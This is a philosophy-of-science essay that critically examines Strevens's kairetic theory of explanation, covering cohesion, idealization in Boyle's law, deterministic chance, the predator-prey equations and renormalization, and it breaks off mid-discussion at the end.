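|---|---|---|
| A red 0.5 kg rock at 8 m/s | Yes | Yes |
| A rock of at least 0.25 kg at 8 m/s or more | Yes | Yes |
| A rock with momentum of at least 2 kg m/s | Yes | Yes |
| A rock with momentum of at least 1 kg m/s | No | Yes |
| A rock with momentum of at least 2 kg m/s, or a strong enough sonic boom | Yes | No, on Strevens's view |

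The kernel is the model with the threshold of 2 kg m/s, because it is the most general cohesive model that entails the breaking. Accuracy does not affect the choice, since every model that entails the breaking entails exactly what we wanted to explain.

The reviewers point out that Strevens says too little about how to apply the procedure in general. He doesn't say how to measure generality, how to measure the similarity between two statements (which accuracy requires), or how to weigh generality, accuracy and cohesion against each other. These omissions matter when a model gains generality by losing accuracy, though not in the window example, where the ranges of the leading candidates are nested and cohesion seems to be all or nothing.

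The reviewers also suggest that the account may undermine itself. Woodward's manipulationist theory might be much more general than Strevens's and only slightly less accurate, in which case it would be the better theory by Strevens's own standards. This objection is weaker, because those standards are for ranking causal models of an event or regularity, and a philosophical theory of explanation isn't such a model.

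### Billy and Suzy

Billy and Suzy each throw a rock at a bottle. Billy's rock shatters it. Suzy's rock flies through the same place a moment later and would have shattered the bottle if Billy had missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Strevens has to treat the two throws as non-contiguous processes, even if the rocks have the same mass and speed and follow almost the same path. Otherwise, its notes explain, we might drop Billy's throw from the model and derive the shattering from Suzy's.

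The simplest derivation of this kind fails for the same reason as the one about the sultan's mother. It relies on a false statement, here that the bottle was still standing when Suzy's rock arrived. A more careful derivation uses only true statements. If Billy's rock arrives after 1.00 seconds and Suzy's after 1.01, then Suzy's rock would reach the bottle's position at 1.01 seconds with enough momentum to shatter a bottle, and the bottle would be standing there unless something had already shattered it. With the laws of physics, these two statements about Suzy's rock and the bottle entail that the bottle was in pieces just after 1.01 seconds. Like Hall's model of the five neurons, this model leaves open which cause produced the effect. To exclude it, Strevens seems to need cohesion, which would have to separate the situations in which Suzy's rock shatters the bottle from those in which Billy's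 does.

It is hard to see how physics could separate these situations. If Billy's rock is delayed by a thousandth of a second at a time, the two rocks arrive together after ten steps, and after eleven Suzy's arrives first and shatters the bottle. The bottle shatters every time, and no step changes either rock's flight much. The situations therefore appear to form a single continuous family, and Suzy's throw counts as a difference-maker.

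Strevens could insist that the process is of a different kind when a different rock breaks the window. But if Billy had thrown alone, weakening would have replaced "this rock" with "a rock" and extended the arrival time to cover both 1.00 and 1.01 seconds. Under this procedure, impacts by different rocks at those two times would therefore have counted as the same kind of process. It isn't clear why they should count as different kinds because Suzy threw one of the rocks.

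According to the Encyclopedia, Strevens applies contiguity more loosely in other cases. He counts airfoils that differ in material and flexibility as contiguous, and also collisions between gas molecules, apparently even where the forces between the molecules follow rather different rules. The Encyclopedia calls for a more systematic basis for these judgments, though it doesn't claim they are obviously wrong. Compared with these cases, it is strange to treat two nearly identical rock throws as processes that differ in kind.

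### Whether physics can measure similarity

Strevens is tentative about where the standard of similarity comes from. He writes, in a sentence Hall quotes, that differences between causal elements are "perhaps to be discerned at the level of fundamental physics". Hall calls this "hopelessly optimistic", and the Encyclopedia also reports doubts about whether physics, or any other science, provides an objective basis for judgments of similarity.

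A speed of 8 m/s is closer to 7 m/s than to 1 m/s. But whole processes differ in speed, mass, shape, material and timing all at once, and physics has no general rule for weighing a difference in speed against a difference in material. Strevens can avoid this problem if the realizers only have to form a region without gaps, since that doesn't require a distance between any two of them. But the L-shaped region and Billy's delayed rock suggest that this condition is too easy to meet. If the realizers also have to be close together, Strevens needs such a rule.

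It is also unclear how people who explain why a window broke could tell whether their explanation is cohesive, since they usually know little about the fundamental physics. According to the Encyclopedia, Strevens holds that an explanation can commit us to claims about the underlying physics even if we don't yet know whether they are true. This is reasonable, since we can be committed to all gold being one kind of substance without knowing any chemistry. But it doesn't explain why we are already so confident that a sonic boom is a different kind of cause from a rock.

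### Hall on organising causal knowledge

Hall thinks that similarity between processes depends on how we can best organise our causal knowledge. He illustrates the value of organisation with a sequence that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5. It looks arbitrary until we write it in rows of four and read down the columns:

| Column | How it begins | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Odd numbers |
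| Second | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | Powers of two |
| Third | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it) |
| Fourth | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | Prime numbers |

We now understand the sequence, although we haven't learned any special new fact about it.

Hall suggests that scientists face a similar task when they classify causal processes. The best classification for a subject lets them state unified, informative causal generalizations that apply widely. Two processes are similar if this classification puts them close together. Rocks, cricket balls and hammers would presumably go together because one generalization about solid objects striking glass covers them all. Sonic booms would go with other pressure waves. On this view, the either-or model is a poor explanation because it combines cases we understand through different generalizations.

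This also suggests a better way to handle Billy and Suzy. Hall argues that in the neuron case, the chain of events from C to E closely resembles many other chains, actual and possible, by which one neuron makes another fire, while A's influence on E does not. Likewise, the chain from Billy's throw to the shattering is like many others in which a rock flies through the air, hits something and breaks it. Before the bottle shattered, Suzy's rock had at most a tiny gravitational pull on it and perhaps a slight effect on the air, and thrown rocks don't usually break bottles that way. So we only have to compare what connected each throw to the shattering, and no longer have to show that the two throws are different kinds of process.

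Hall offers this as a proposal, and says that we still need a proper theory of how to organise causal information effectively. Anyone constructing one would have to specify for whom the organisation is effective. If effectiveness depends on what human minds find easy to use, creatures with other minds might draw the line between rocks and booms differently, and so reach different explanations of the same broken window. That would be hard to reconcile with Strevens's view that an explanation is a set of facts in the world, which we discover.

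### Rubenstein on the structure of properties

Rubenstein bases cohesion on similarities between properties. Colours, masses and volumes of sound each form a family whose members stand in definite relations to one another. Orange lies between red and yellow, and scarlet is closer to crimson than to cyan. Rubenstein calls such a family a property-space. In a continuous property-space, a property is cohesive if it occupies a connected region. Among the real numbers, the interval from 0 to 1 is connected, but the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 together are not. Red is therefore cohesive, whereas "red or green" occupies two separate regions and is not.

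In some property-spaces all the points are separate, so no two points are connected in this sense. Rubenstein's example is a political spectrum with five positions: far left, centre-left, centre, centre-right and far right. Here a property can count as cohesive if it leaves out nothing between its members. "Far left or centre-left" counts as cohesive, but "far left or centre" doesn't, because it skips the centre-left.

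A cause is cohesive if it involves a cohesive property from a single property-space, or if it is a conjunction (an "and" statement) of such causes. "Red or round" fails because no single property-space contains both colours and shapes. "A momentum of at least 2 or a boom of at least 1" presumably fails for the same reason. The L-shaped region is no longer a problem, because we can't describe it by giving one range for momentum and another for boom. "A momentum of at least 2" passes because momentum is a quantity with its own scale.

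The account also helps with the case of Lucy and the sandcastle. For Rubenstein, a basic cohesive cause consists of a particular object having a cohesive property. We can therefore weaken the description of what her rock was like, but we can't replace the rock itself with "some object or other".

Rubenstein answers the worry that property-spaces are as mysterious as Strevens's causal similarity space by pointing out that scientists already depend on them whenever they fit a curve to data. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and researchers prefer a simple one. But which curves are simple depends on how researchers order the values along the axes. For example, neuroscientists plot how strongly a neuron fires as the angle or colour of an image changes. If they put the angles or colours in an arbitrary order, a smooth curve would become jagged. Since this way of reasoning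 works, we have good reason to think that the similarities it relies on are real and that we can recognise them.

Rubenstein doubts that fundamental physics alone can supply these similarities, because physically very different things can share a higher-level property. He would look instead to the role a property plays in the regularities of its own subject. Colours, for example, belong together because of how they interact with light and visual systems. In this he follows Weatherson, who thinks an explanation in a particular science has to be cohesive from that science's perspective, whatever the underlying physical mechanisms. Hall's proposal is similar, but concerns processes rather than properties.

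Rubenstein also imagines that red and green have something physically fundamental in common. In this case, there are two kinds of photon, and all red and green things, and nothing else, absorb one kind and reflect the other. We would still explain why the trained pigeon pecked by saying that the target was red, rather than red or green. The pigeon's visual system responds to colour and not to kinds of photon, so what matters is similarity in colour. If this is right, physical unity doesn't guarantee the kind of cohesion that explanations need.

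The account is less helpful with processes. In the case of the supersonic projectile, the angles at which it hits the window and those at which it just misses form one unbroken range, so Rubenstein's condition on causes allows us to group them. "Suzy threw a rock" is also a cohesive cause, so cohesion among properties can't by itself exclude her throw. Rubenstein has some sympathy with applying cohesion to whole processes, as Strevens does, and thinks this is compatible with his own approach. The most promising combination may be to use Rubenstein's property-spaces to limit how far we weaken the description of a cause, and Hall's comparison between processes to exclude backups.

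Strevens could adopt this combination and keep most of his procedure, but he would have to give up the idea that physics alone determines what is cohesive. His account might also become circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that causal claims outside fundamental physics are really claims about what the abstraction procedure yields. If the procedure takes its standard of similarity from causal generalizations about rocks and glass, it presupposes the kind of claim it is supposed to produce. Rubenstein mentions an approach that might avoid this, in which the best overall summary of the regularities fixes the structure of all the higher-level property-spaces at once, so that no single generalization about rocks or glass has to come first.

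## Boyle's law and the trade of accuracy for generality

In the broken window example, every model worth considering entailed exactly that the window broke, so we never had to give up any accuracy. Boyle's law is a harder case. According to the law, pressure times volume stays constant for a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. Real gases obey the law only approximately, and the standard explanation of the law makes assumptions that are false of every real gas.

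### Deriving the law

The simplest textbook derivation treats a gas as N molecules of mass m in a cubic box of side length L. Let v be one molecule's speed toward the right-hand wall.

1. The molecule bounces off the wall and reverses, which gives the wall a momentum of 2mv.
2. It travels to the opposite wall and back, a distance of 2L, so it hits the right-hand wall once every 2L/v seconds.
3. Its average force on the wall is therefore 2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L.
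4. The wall has an area of L², so the molecule contributes mv²/L³ to the pressure. This equals mv²/V, where V is the volume of the box.
5. Adding up all N molecules gives PV = Nm⟨v²⟩, where P is the pressure and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over the molecules.

The temperature fixes ⟨v²⟩, so at a constant temperature PV is constant too.

Step 2 assumes that the molecule flies straight from wall to wall. In a real gas it keeps hitting other molecules, which also pull on it from a distance. As Strevens describes it, the standard explanation leaves out these long-range forces and treats the molecules as infinitely small, so that they hit the walls but never one another. The textbook discussed in *Gender in the Substance of Chemistry, Part 1* idealizes less, allowing brief, infrequent collisions in which the molecules lose no kinetic energy overall.

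Doyle, Egan and colleagues, in *Non-Factive Understanding*, give a more advanced derivation that relies on the same assumption. It starts from the partition function Z, which is the sum of e^(−E/kT) over all possible states of the gas, where E is the energy of a state, T the temperature and k a constant. If the molecules don't interact, Z splits into one factor for each of the N molecules. Each factor is proportional to the volume V, since a molecule in a box twice the size has twice as many places to be, so Z is proportional to V^N. The pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with V, which is NkT/V. If the molecules do interact, the energy depends on all their positions together, and Z doesn't split this way.

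### From one flask to every gas

Strevens's procedure starts from single events. Suppose someone pushes in a piston, halving the volume of the helium in a flask and doubling its pressure. A fully detailed causal model would give the position and velocity of every atom. Abstraction removes nearly all of this detail, because almost any other arrangement of the atoms at the same temperature would have produced the same pressure. The model keeps the starting volume, the temperature, the push, and the way atoms produce pressure by hitting the walls.

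To explain the law instead of this one event, we drop the conditions peculiar to the flask and keep the causal mechanism. According to the Notre Dame review, Strevens's "fundamental theorem" is that explanations of a causal generalization and of any instance of it use the same mechanism.

The mechanism concerns particles in motion and the law concerns gases, so they have to be connected by a further statement, which Strevens calls a basing generalization. One of his examples is "All water is H₂O". Here it would be roughly that gases consist of freely moving molecules that are far apart. He requires the two properties to be entangled, meaning that the generalization holds widely enough and that if a thing had lacked the first property, it would also have lacked the second. This seems to be true of the helium, because if it had been a liquid, its atoms would have been close together. Entanglement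 is a weak relation, in that being a gas doesn't have to cause the atoms to be far apart.

### False assumptions

An idealization is a false assumption that scientists make deliberately to simplify a model. Strevens requires causal models to be veridical, which idealizations seem to violate. He answers that they distort only factors that make no difference to what is being explained. For example, a model can assume that the molecules in a flask of gas never collide, because collisions change every molecule's path but not whether the gas obeys Boyle's law. In the simplest case, two identical molecules collide head-on and exchange velocities, so the walls receive the same impacts as if the molecules had passed through each other.

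If collisions make no difference, we could simply leave them out of the explanation. Strevens thinks we deny that they happen partly for simplicity, but also to show readers that collisions don't matter, which they might not have expected. The explanation itself contains nothing false, because its real content is that the law holds whether or not the molecules collide.

Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Idealisations in Economics*, adds that we can't judge how serious an idealization is by counting what it leaves out. Collisions between gas molecules make no difference to pressure times volume, but they make a big difference to how fast a gas spreads out of an open container. Assuming that molecules don't collide can therefore be harmless for one explanandum and disastrous for another. Weatherson uses this point against the economist Milton Friedman, who took the success of models with perfectly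 rational agents in some parts of economics as evidence that such models would also be right about discrimination in competitive labour markets. But if the models succeed because irrationality happens not to matter there, their success is no evidence about whether it matters to discrimination.

*SIDEs* (2024), which begins with Boyle's law, examines methods that explain the outputs of AI systems. It finds that the simplifications in leading methods, including those that score how much each input feature mattered, fail as idealizations.

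Some philosophers defend the assumption that gas molecules don't interact as approximately true. Doyle and colleagues reply that more than a few molecules in a gas interact. Strevens doesn't need this defence, since his account allows an assumption to be wildly false about something that makes no difference. Doyle and colleagues' more serious objection is that the assumption conflicts with the rest of the derivation. Without some interaction between its molecules, a gas would never reach equilibrium, and its pressure and temperature would not be well defined. So collisions seem to make a difference after all. I think the best reply for Strevens is that Boyle's law is about gases that already have a steady temperature. Collisions help to explain how a gas reached that state, which is a different explanandum.

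Other critics doubt that we can always separate the factors that matter from those that don't. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many of the best scientific models do not divide into an accurate part about relevant factors and a distorted part about irrelevant ones. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* proposes that such models can still explain phenomena, because systems with very different physical features often behave alike on a large scale.

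Liquid helium may be a case of this kind. Doyle and colleagues report that if we treat it as a quantum gas of non-interacting atoms, we predict a change of phase at 3.3 kelvin. This is about 50% above the 2.17 kelvin at which experimenters find that helium becomes a superfluid. The atoms in fact interact strongly. Strevens could say that the interactions affect only the temperature of the change and not whether it happens. But we can't establish this from a model without interactions, because it shows only what would happen if their strength were zero. Likewise, we can't learn from the ideal gas model alone that collisions are irrelevant to Boyle's law. We also need experiments or a second derivation that includes collisions. Zero ablation of part of a neural network has the same limitation, since it shows only what happens when that part's output is set to zero.

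### When a less accurate model may win

If a causal model entails only that the outcome lies in a certain range, Strevens judges the model's accuracy by how close the outcome in that range furthest from the explanandum comes to matching it.

Suppose the atoms in the flask take up some space but don't attract one another. At low density, PV is then approximately NkT(1 + x), where x is a small number proportional to the density. If x is 0.001 at first, halving the volume doubles x to 0.002, and the pressure rises by a factor of 2 × 1.002/1.001, or about 2.002. The idealized model entails a factor of exactly 2.

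Whether the idealized model is wrong to ignore the size of the atoms depends on what we want to explain. Their size made no difference to the pressure roughly doubling, so the model is perfectly accurate for explaining that. But their size is a difference-maker for the pressure rising by a factor of 2.002, so the model's explanation of that increase is incomplete.

Strevens thinks an explanation can be right to leave out a difference-maker. His example, which Potochnik discusses in *Explanation and Understanding*, is the exact orbit of Mars. The pull of the other planets slightly changes the orbit, but he suggests omitting them because this makes the explanation so much more general. He accepts that difference-makers dropped in this way "literally make no contribution to our understanding of the explanandum".

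Potochnik objects that this breaks the account's core link between making a difference and being relevant to the explanation. It also seems wrong about astronomy, since some explanations of Mars's orbit are about exactly these small disturbances. She would let the person asking the question decide which causes to take for granted. If we take the sun's pull for granted and ask why Mars has its exact orbit, the other planets become the main part of the answer.

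Strevens could also avoid the problem by making the explanandum less exact. The other planets make no difference to the fact that the orbit is roughly an ellipse, so ordinary elimination removes them without losing accuracy. This seems better to me than saying that a cause of the exact orbit contributes nothing to our understanding of it. But it makes the trade of accuracy for generality look like a choice between two questions rather than between two answers to the same question.

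### Probability without chance

By the same reasoning, a statistical explanation can be better even when the process involves no chance. Biologists may explain why a trait spread by showing that animals with the trait were more likely to survive and breed. Where a particular animal was when a predator came past may have fully determined whether it survived. Strevens argues that omitting such details makes the model far more general and only slightly less able to predict that the trait would spread. In *bigger than chaos*, an interview with 3:AM, he describes how models of natural selection reduce mating, foraging, predation and disease to a few rates of birth, predation and death.

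The standard explanation of Boyle's law also needs probabilities. The volume and temperature of the helium don't strictly entail its pressure, because in a tiny proportion of the possible arrangements of atoms, hardly any would momentarily hit one of the walls. By Strevens's rule for ranges, the worst of these arrangements determines the accuracy of the model, however rare it is, so without probabilities the explanation would count as very inaccurate.

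In *Difference-making and Deterministic Chance*, Bhogal thinks this problem affects nearly every explanation outside physics. In his example, we explain why a batch of peas is smooth by saying that both parent plants carried two copies of the gene variant for smoothness. This doesn't entail that the peas are smooth, because a mutation could have made them wrinkled. The physical facts that prevented a mutation therefore made a difference, yet no geneticist would mention them. Bhogal doubts that Strevens's theory of probabilistic explanation helps here.

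We can't dismiss these facts as making only a small or occasional difference, because they decided between smooth and wrinkled peas, and in every case they settle whether there is a mutation. Bhogal instead grades an explanation by how often it applies. Let A be the proposed cause and B the outcome. The explanation's robustness is the proportion of physically possible worlds with B in which A explains B. Its precision is the proportion of physically possible worlds with A in which A explains B.

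To use invented numbers, suppose that someone grows peas in 1,000 equally weighted worlds and that the peas are smooth in 600 of them.

| Explanation of why the peas are smooth | Worlds where the cause is present | Worlds where it explains smoothness | Robustness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact state of every particle | 1 | 1 | 1/600 | 1 |
| Both parents had two copies of the variant | 300 | 299 | 299/600 | 299/300 |
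| The peas had parent plants | 1,000 | 600 | 1 | 600/1,000 |

The last row follows Bhogal's simplifying assumption that any information about an outcome's causes counts as an explanation of it, though perhaps a bad one. The particle explanation has perfect precision and almost no robustness. The fact that the peas had parents is maximally robust but gives us little reason to expect smooth peas. The genetic explanation does fairly well on both, which is why we prefer it.

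There are infinitely many physically possible worlds, so we can't find these proportions by counting. We need a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of worlds. Bhogal argues that this measure is a kind of objective chance, and that it takes values between 0 and 1 even if the laws of nature are deterministic. Many philosophers find that hard to accept, because if the present state of the world guarantees that a coin will land heads, the chance of heads seems to be 1 already. Bhogal argues that we need such chances to make sense of explanations that we clearly value. He admits that this isn't conclusive, since another theory might make sense of these explanations without them, and he doesn't mind if others call the measure something other than chance.

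If explanations are facts in the world, what counts as a typical world can't depend only on what we know. Strevens therefore needs some objective probability, whether or not it is chance.

### How much accuracy is generality worth?

Schupbach and Hartmann complain in the Notre Dame review that Strevens doesn't say how to measure generality and accuracy or how to weigh them against each other. The helium example shows why this matters. A veridical model can't include the claim that the atoms have no size, but it can include a limit for x, the correction due to their size. The table below shows what follows from three such limits for the helium, whose pressure actually rose by a factor of 2.002.

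| Limits on x before compression | Factor by which the pressure rises | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | 2 to 2.002 | 0.002 |
| 0 to 0.01 | 2 to 2.02 | 0.018 |
| 0 to 0.05 | 2 to 2.095 | 0.093 |

Each model is more general and less accurate than the one above it. We can rank the models by generality and by accuracy without any special measure, but the two rankings are opposite, and Strevens's account does not determine which model is best overall.

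The problem disappears if the explanandum includes a tolerance. Suppose we ask why the pressure rose by a factor of between 1.98 and 2.02. The third model fails because it allows a factor of 2.095, and the most general model that passes has a limit of about 0.01. We don't need a rule for how much accuracy to give up for generality, but somebody has to choose the tolerance. Researchers who prune neural networks make a similar choice when they set a threshold for how much of the original behaviour a circuit may lose.

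Perhaps scientific practice could show how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in generality. Strevens calls his project purely descriptive, so he could look at which trades scientists accept. Schupbach and Hartmann doubt that he works this way, since he relies heavily on invented cases such as Rasputin's death and draws on psychology only once in *Depth*. They think he is either giving a theory of how we ought to explain things and misdescribing it, or using the wrong kind of evidence for a descriptive theory.

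Scientists may not all trade accuracy for generality at the same rate. Bhogal suspects that physicists typically value precision highly, sociologists care more about robustness, and biologists are somewhere in between. He doesn't think any of them is mistaken, and rules out only extreme preferences, such as giving up a great deal of precision for a tiny gain in robustness. Strevens could say something similar about accuracy and generality, but then the best explanation of an event would depend on who wants it, whereas he thinks explanations are facts in the world.

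Schupbach and Hartmann's other objection, that Strevens's standards might favour Woodward's theory over his own, is harder to dismiss than it looked. Those standards apply to causal models, not philosophical theories. But Strevens wants to explain why we give the explanations we do, and an answer might well be a causal explanation of a regularity in human behaviour, in which case the standards would apply to it.

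Even so, the objection fails as it stands, because the trade is between abstractions of a veridical model, and everything in an abstraction must follow from the original model. If Woodward's theory followed from the true causal story of how scientists explain things, Strevens could accept it as a true but less detailed description of their practice. Otherwise, it wouldn't be an abstraction of that story, and the trade wouldn't apply to it.

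### Neither too detailed nor too abstract

Weatherson calls the general difficulty the Goldilocks problem. We like explanations to be fairly abstract, but not too abstract, and a theory of explanation should explain why. Strevens relies on cohesion to rule out models that are too abstract, but the notion of cohesion is unclear, so a solution without it would be attractive.

In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) answers Laura Franklin-Hall, who argues that Woodward's theory favours absurdly abstract causes because they cover more of the ways the outcome could have come about. Blanchard's answer draws on the purpose Woodward's theory gives to explanation, which is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. An intervention sets one variable without directly changing anything else in the situation.

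His main example is the pigeon trained to peck at red, which on this occasion sees a scarlet card. Consider three variables:

- Scarlet is 1 if the card is scarlet and 0 if it is cyan.
- Red is 1 if the card is any shade of red and 0 if it is any other colour.
- Full is 1 if the card is red, or someone tickles the pigeon, or someone offers it food. It is 0 if none of these is true.

Red explains the pecking better than Scarlet does. We learn from Scarlet only that a cyan card would have prevented the pecking, but Red also shows that any other non-red card would have prevented it and that another shade of red would not.

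Full is more abstract than Red, but it doesn't improve on Red in the same way, because it leaves out information that Red includes. If we know only that Full was 1, we can't tell whether changing only the card's colour would have stopped the pecking, since someone might have been tickling the pigeon. Blanchard concludes that covering more cases improves an explanation only when the new cases are alternatives to the old ones, as different colours of the same card are. Tickling the pigeon is not an alternative to showing it a red card, since both can happen at once.

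This removes the reason for preferring Full, but it doesn't yet make Red better, because Full also contains information that Red lacks. To break the tie, Blanchard adds a principle he calls Specificity. An explanation that uses Full suggests that preventing a tickle might have stopped the pecking, but that would have changed nothing, because nobody tickled the pigeon. An explanation that uses Red doesn't make this false suggestion.

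The solution explains why an explanation of a broken window should cite a rock above a certain speed, rather than "a rock or a bomb". It has an advantage over cohesion because it doesn't rely on physics to determine how similar rocks and bombs are. But the second half of the solution depends on what an explanation suggests, and a true statement can suggest something misleading. Strevens could reply that this is a fault in how we communicate an explanation, not in the facts that make it up.

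Blanchard's solution also covers only single events. He thinks that if someone asks why pigeons peck in general, a list of all the possible causes is a perfectly good answer. That may be right about pecking, but for Boyle's law we want one mechanism that covers helium, nitrogen and other gases, and he doesn't say how abstract it should be. His solution also doesn't settle how much accuracy to give up. In Woodward's theory, an explanation can be adequate even if it gives the wrong result for some interventions, though it is better if it gets more of them right. Someone who uses the ideal gas to explain the pressure in the flask still has to decide whether 2 is close enough to 2.002.

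## Predator and prey equations and physically different systems

The predator and prey equations are a problem for Strevens because cohesion requires the ways of realizing a causal model to form one family of similar physical processes. Helium and nitrogen both obey Boyle's law because their molecules fly about and hit the walls of their container. Ecologists apply a single pair of equations to animals that have much less in common. Lions stalk zebras, whereas a spider waits in its web for flies, yet the same equations can describe how both pairs of populations rise and fall.

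### The Lotka-Volterra equations

Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra each arrived at the equations in the 1920s. Strevens discusses them in his chapter of Robertson and Wilson's *Levels of Explanation* (2024). If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, then:

dx/dt = Rx − Pxy

dy/dt = Qxy − Sy

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Rx is the rate at which the prey reproduce. Pxy is the rate at which predators eat them. It is proportional to both populations because each predator catches more when there are more prey, and more predators catch more in total. Qxy is the rate at which predators reproduce, assuming this depends on how much they eat. Sy is the rate at which predators die. The constants R, P, Q and S differ from one pair of species to another.

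Neither population changes if x = S/Q and y = R/P. From other starting points, the populations cycle around these values. The prey multiply, the predators multiply by eating them, the prey collapse, and the predators starve. The averages over a full cycle are still S/Q and R/P. Dividing the first equation by x gives the proportional growth rate of the prey, R − Py. The prey population ends a full cycle where it started, so this rate must average zero over the cycle, and the predator population y must average R/P.

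The equations also make the surprising prediction that a poison that kills predators and prey at the same rate will increase the number of prey at equilibrium. With the invented values R = 1, P = 0.02, Q = 0.001 and S = 0.5, there are 500 prey and 50 predators at equilibrium. If the poison kills both at an extra rate of 0.1, R falls to 0.9 and S rises to 0.6, and the new equilibrium has 600 prey and 45 predators. The prey increase because the poison also kills the animals that eat them. Strevens says that equations this simple rarely predict actual numbers well but can explain qualitative results, such as the shift toward prey.

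An animal counts as a predator in these equations just by eating the prey and breeding at the stated rates, whether it hunts with a lion's muscles or a spider's silk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it fairly plausible that the two pairs of species are physically disparate, though its notes point out that all four animals are carbon-based and have DNA. One could also argue that lions and spiders share a distant ancestor, so they are connected by a chain of animals that each closely resemble their parents. If we imagine suitable prey for every animal in the chain, we may get a family of systems without gaps, much as we did by delaying Billy's rock a thousandth of a second at a time. Strevens does not use this argument. He accepts that the equations cover disparate mechanisms and therefore fail as a standalone explanation.

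### Frameworks and black boxes

Strevens recognises two ways of extending an explanation. We can elongate it by tracing the causes further back in time, which he regards as an optional ideal. We can also deepen it by showing how its laws arise from lower-level processes. Potochnik reports that Strevens considers depth compulsory for a standalone explanation, the kind he thinks gives full understanding.

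Strevens allows for less deep explanations by using a framework, a set of facts that an explanation presupposes and does not try to explain. Suppose a man drank poison and survived because he took an antidote. The poison did not help him survive, but without it the antidote would have made no difference. If we ask why he survived, given that he drank poison, we put the poison in the framework and look for difference-makers only among the remaining facts, and the antidote is then a difference-maker.

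We can treat lions and zebras the same way. Suppose a drought has raised the death rates of both equally, and we want to know why there are now more zebras per lion. We put into the framework the fact that lions eat zebras at a rate of roughly Pxy and turn the meat into new lions at a rate of Qxy. We treat how they do this as a black box, relying on what it does without describing how it works. We then derive the change from how births and deaths add up. Cohesion is no longer an obstacle, because Strevens applies it only to what an explanation is meant to explain, and the hunting and digestion are inside the box.

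Strevens considers the result acceptable but inferior to an explanation that describes what the predation consists in. To deepen it, an ecologist would have to find out how lions hunt, how their bodies use meat, and so on at lower levels. Strevens remarks that this may mean visiting many university departments, ending with physics.

According to the Encyclopedia's notes, it is doubtful that his theory justifies this advice. If the realizers of the equations are too varied, describing each in detail does not seem to make them less so. But adding detail to the model itself can reduce the variety of systems it covers. A model that includes the equations and also states that the predators are lions, which hunt in a certain way, no longer applies to spiders. It may well be cohesive, though it is much less general. The deepened explanation for spiders would be different, and Strevens accepts that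 "there is no single explanation of stability across the ecosystems in question".

### Whether ecologists want the box opened

Potochnik objects that this ranking does not match how biologists behave. If they preferred deep standalone explanations, we would expect them to gradually replace terms such as "predator", "fitness" and "camouflage", which group physically different things by what they do. Biologists sometimes investigate where such a term applies, but seldom eliminate it. Even Strevens's examples tend to rely on frameworks. For example, he thinks it is right to explain Rasputin's death by the conspirators' decision to kill him and to leave the means in a black box.

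She also finds little support for the ranking in his theory. Strevens says there may be ways other than cohesion to exclude explanations such as "a rock or a sonic boom", but admits that he can't formulate a requirement that does this and also allows black boxes in a standalone explanation. He will give up a little accuracy to make the explanation of Mars's orbit more general, so it is not obvious why giving up some cohesion for the same purpose should make an explanation worse. Potochnik would accept explanations with frameworks as complete. Weslake holds the related view that sciences such as biology surpass fundamental physics in at least one kind of depth.

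The problem with Potochnik's proposal is that if we can put any mechanism into a black box without making the explanation worse, we can do this with the broken window too. We could presuppose that something put enough pressure on the glass, without saying what, and our explanation would cover rocks and sonic booms equally well. Potochnik can again leave the choice to the person asking, since people who ask why a window broke usually want to know what hit it. That is reasonable, but Strevens doesn't want the quality of an explanation to depend on the audience.

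The evidence from practice is also weaker than it first appears. A mechanic who never asks why petrol burns may still think the answer would improve his understanding of engines, but leave the question to chemists. Likewise, ecologists who use the equations without studying digestion show only that they find such explanations good enough for their work, not that a deeper one would be no better.

Still, Strevens means his account to be descriptive, so he needs some sign that scientists rank explanations as he does. The Encyclopedia suggests that he may be describing scientists' commitments, including a commitment to the realizers being cohesive, rather than their habits. If so, ecologists who learned how little spiders and lions have in common should conclude that the equations explained less than they had supposed. They seem more likely to be impressed. Potochnik thinks we gain insight when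 we grasp that one mathematical relationship holds in such different communities.

On this point, the account therefore seems to be a correction to how ecologists explain things. The correction may be right, but Strevens can't support it by citing explanations that ecologists already accept. He needs an independent reason to think they are missing something.

### Magnets and fluids

Physics presents a harder case, because here scientists seem to explain a shared pattern by showing that the physical differences don't matter. If we heat water in a strong sealed vessel, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until the difference disappears at a critical temperature. A magnet loses its magnetization in a similar way as it approaches its own critical temperature. Let t be the distance below the critical temperature, divided by the critical temperature. When t is small, the difference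 in density shrinks roughly in proportion to t^0.33, and so does the magnetization of a magnet whose atoms point either up or down along one axis. In both cases, dividing t by eight roughly halves the quantity.

Physicists call this shared behaviour universality, and they explain it by renormalization. One version for the magnet goes as follows:

1. Picture the magnet as a grid of atoms, each of which points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours.
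2. Group the atoms into blocks, and replace each block with a single arrow that points the way most of its atoms do.
3. Work out how strongly neighbouring blocks affect one another, and shrink the picture so that blocks take the place of atoms.
4. Repeat.

At the critical temperature there are aligned patches of every size, so the picture looks much the same after each round, a property called scale invariance. Slightly below that temperature, each round multiplies t by some factor A and the magnetization by some factor B. Most details of the original forces, such as a slight pull between atoms two places apart, weaken each round and eventually stop mattering.

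Suppose it takes n rounds for t to grow to 1, so that Aⁿt = 1. If the magnetization is then M, it was originally M/Bⁿ, which equals M × t^(log B / log A). With A = 8 and B = 2, the exponent is 1/3. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system, for instance whether its atoms have two possible directions or many, but not on the details that faded away. In a flat sheet of the same kind of magnet, it is 1/8. We can treat a fluid the same way by dividing space into cells and marking each one as dense or sparse.

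Franklin (2018) argues that this version, which works directly with blocks in space, does not adequately explain universality, and that a version using field theory does. One reason for caution is that someone still has to show that the details of real fluids stop mattering as those of the magnet do.

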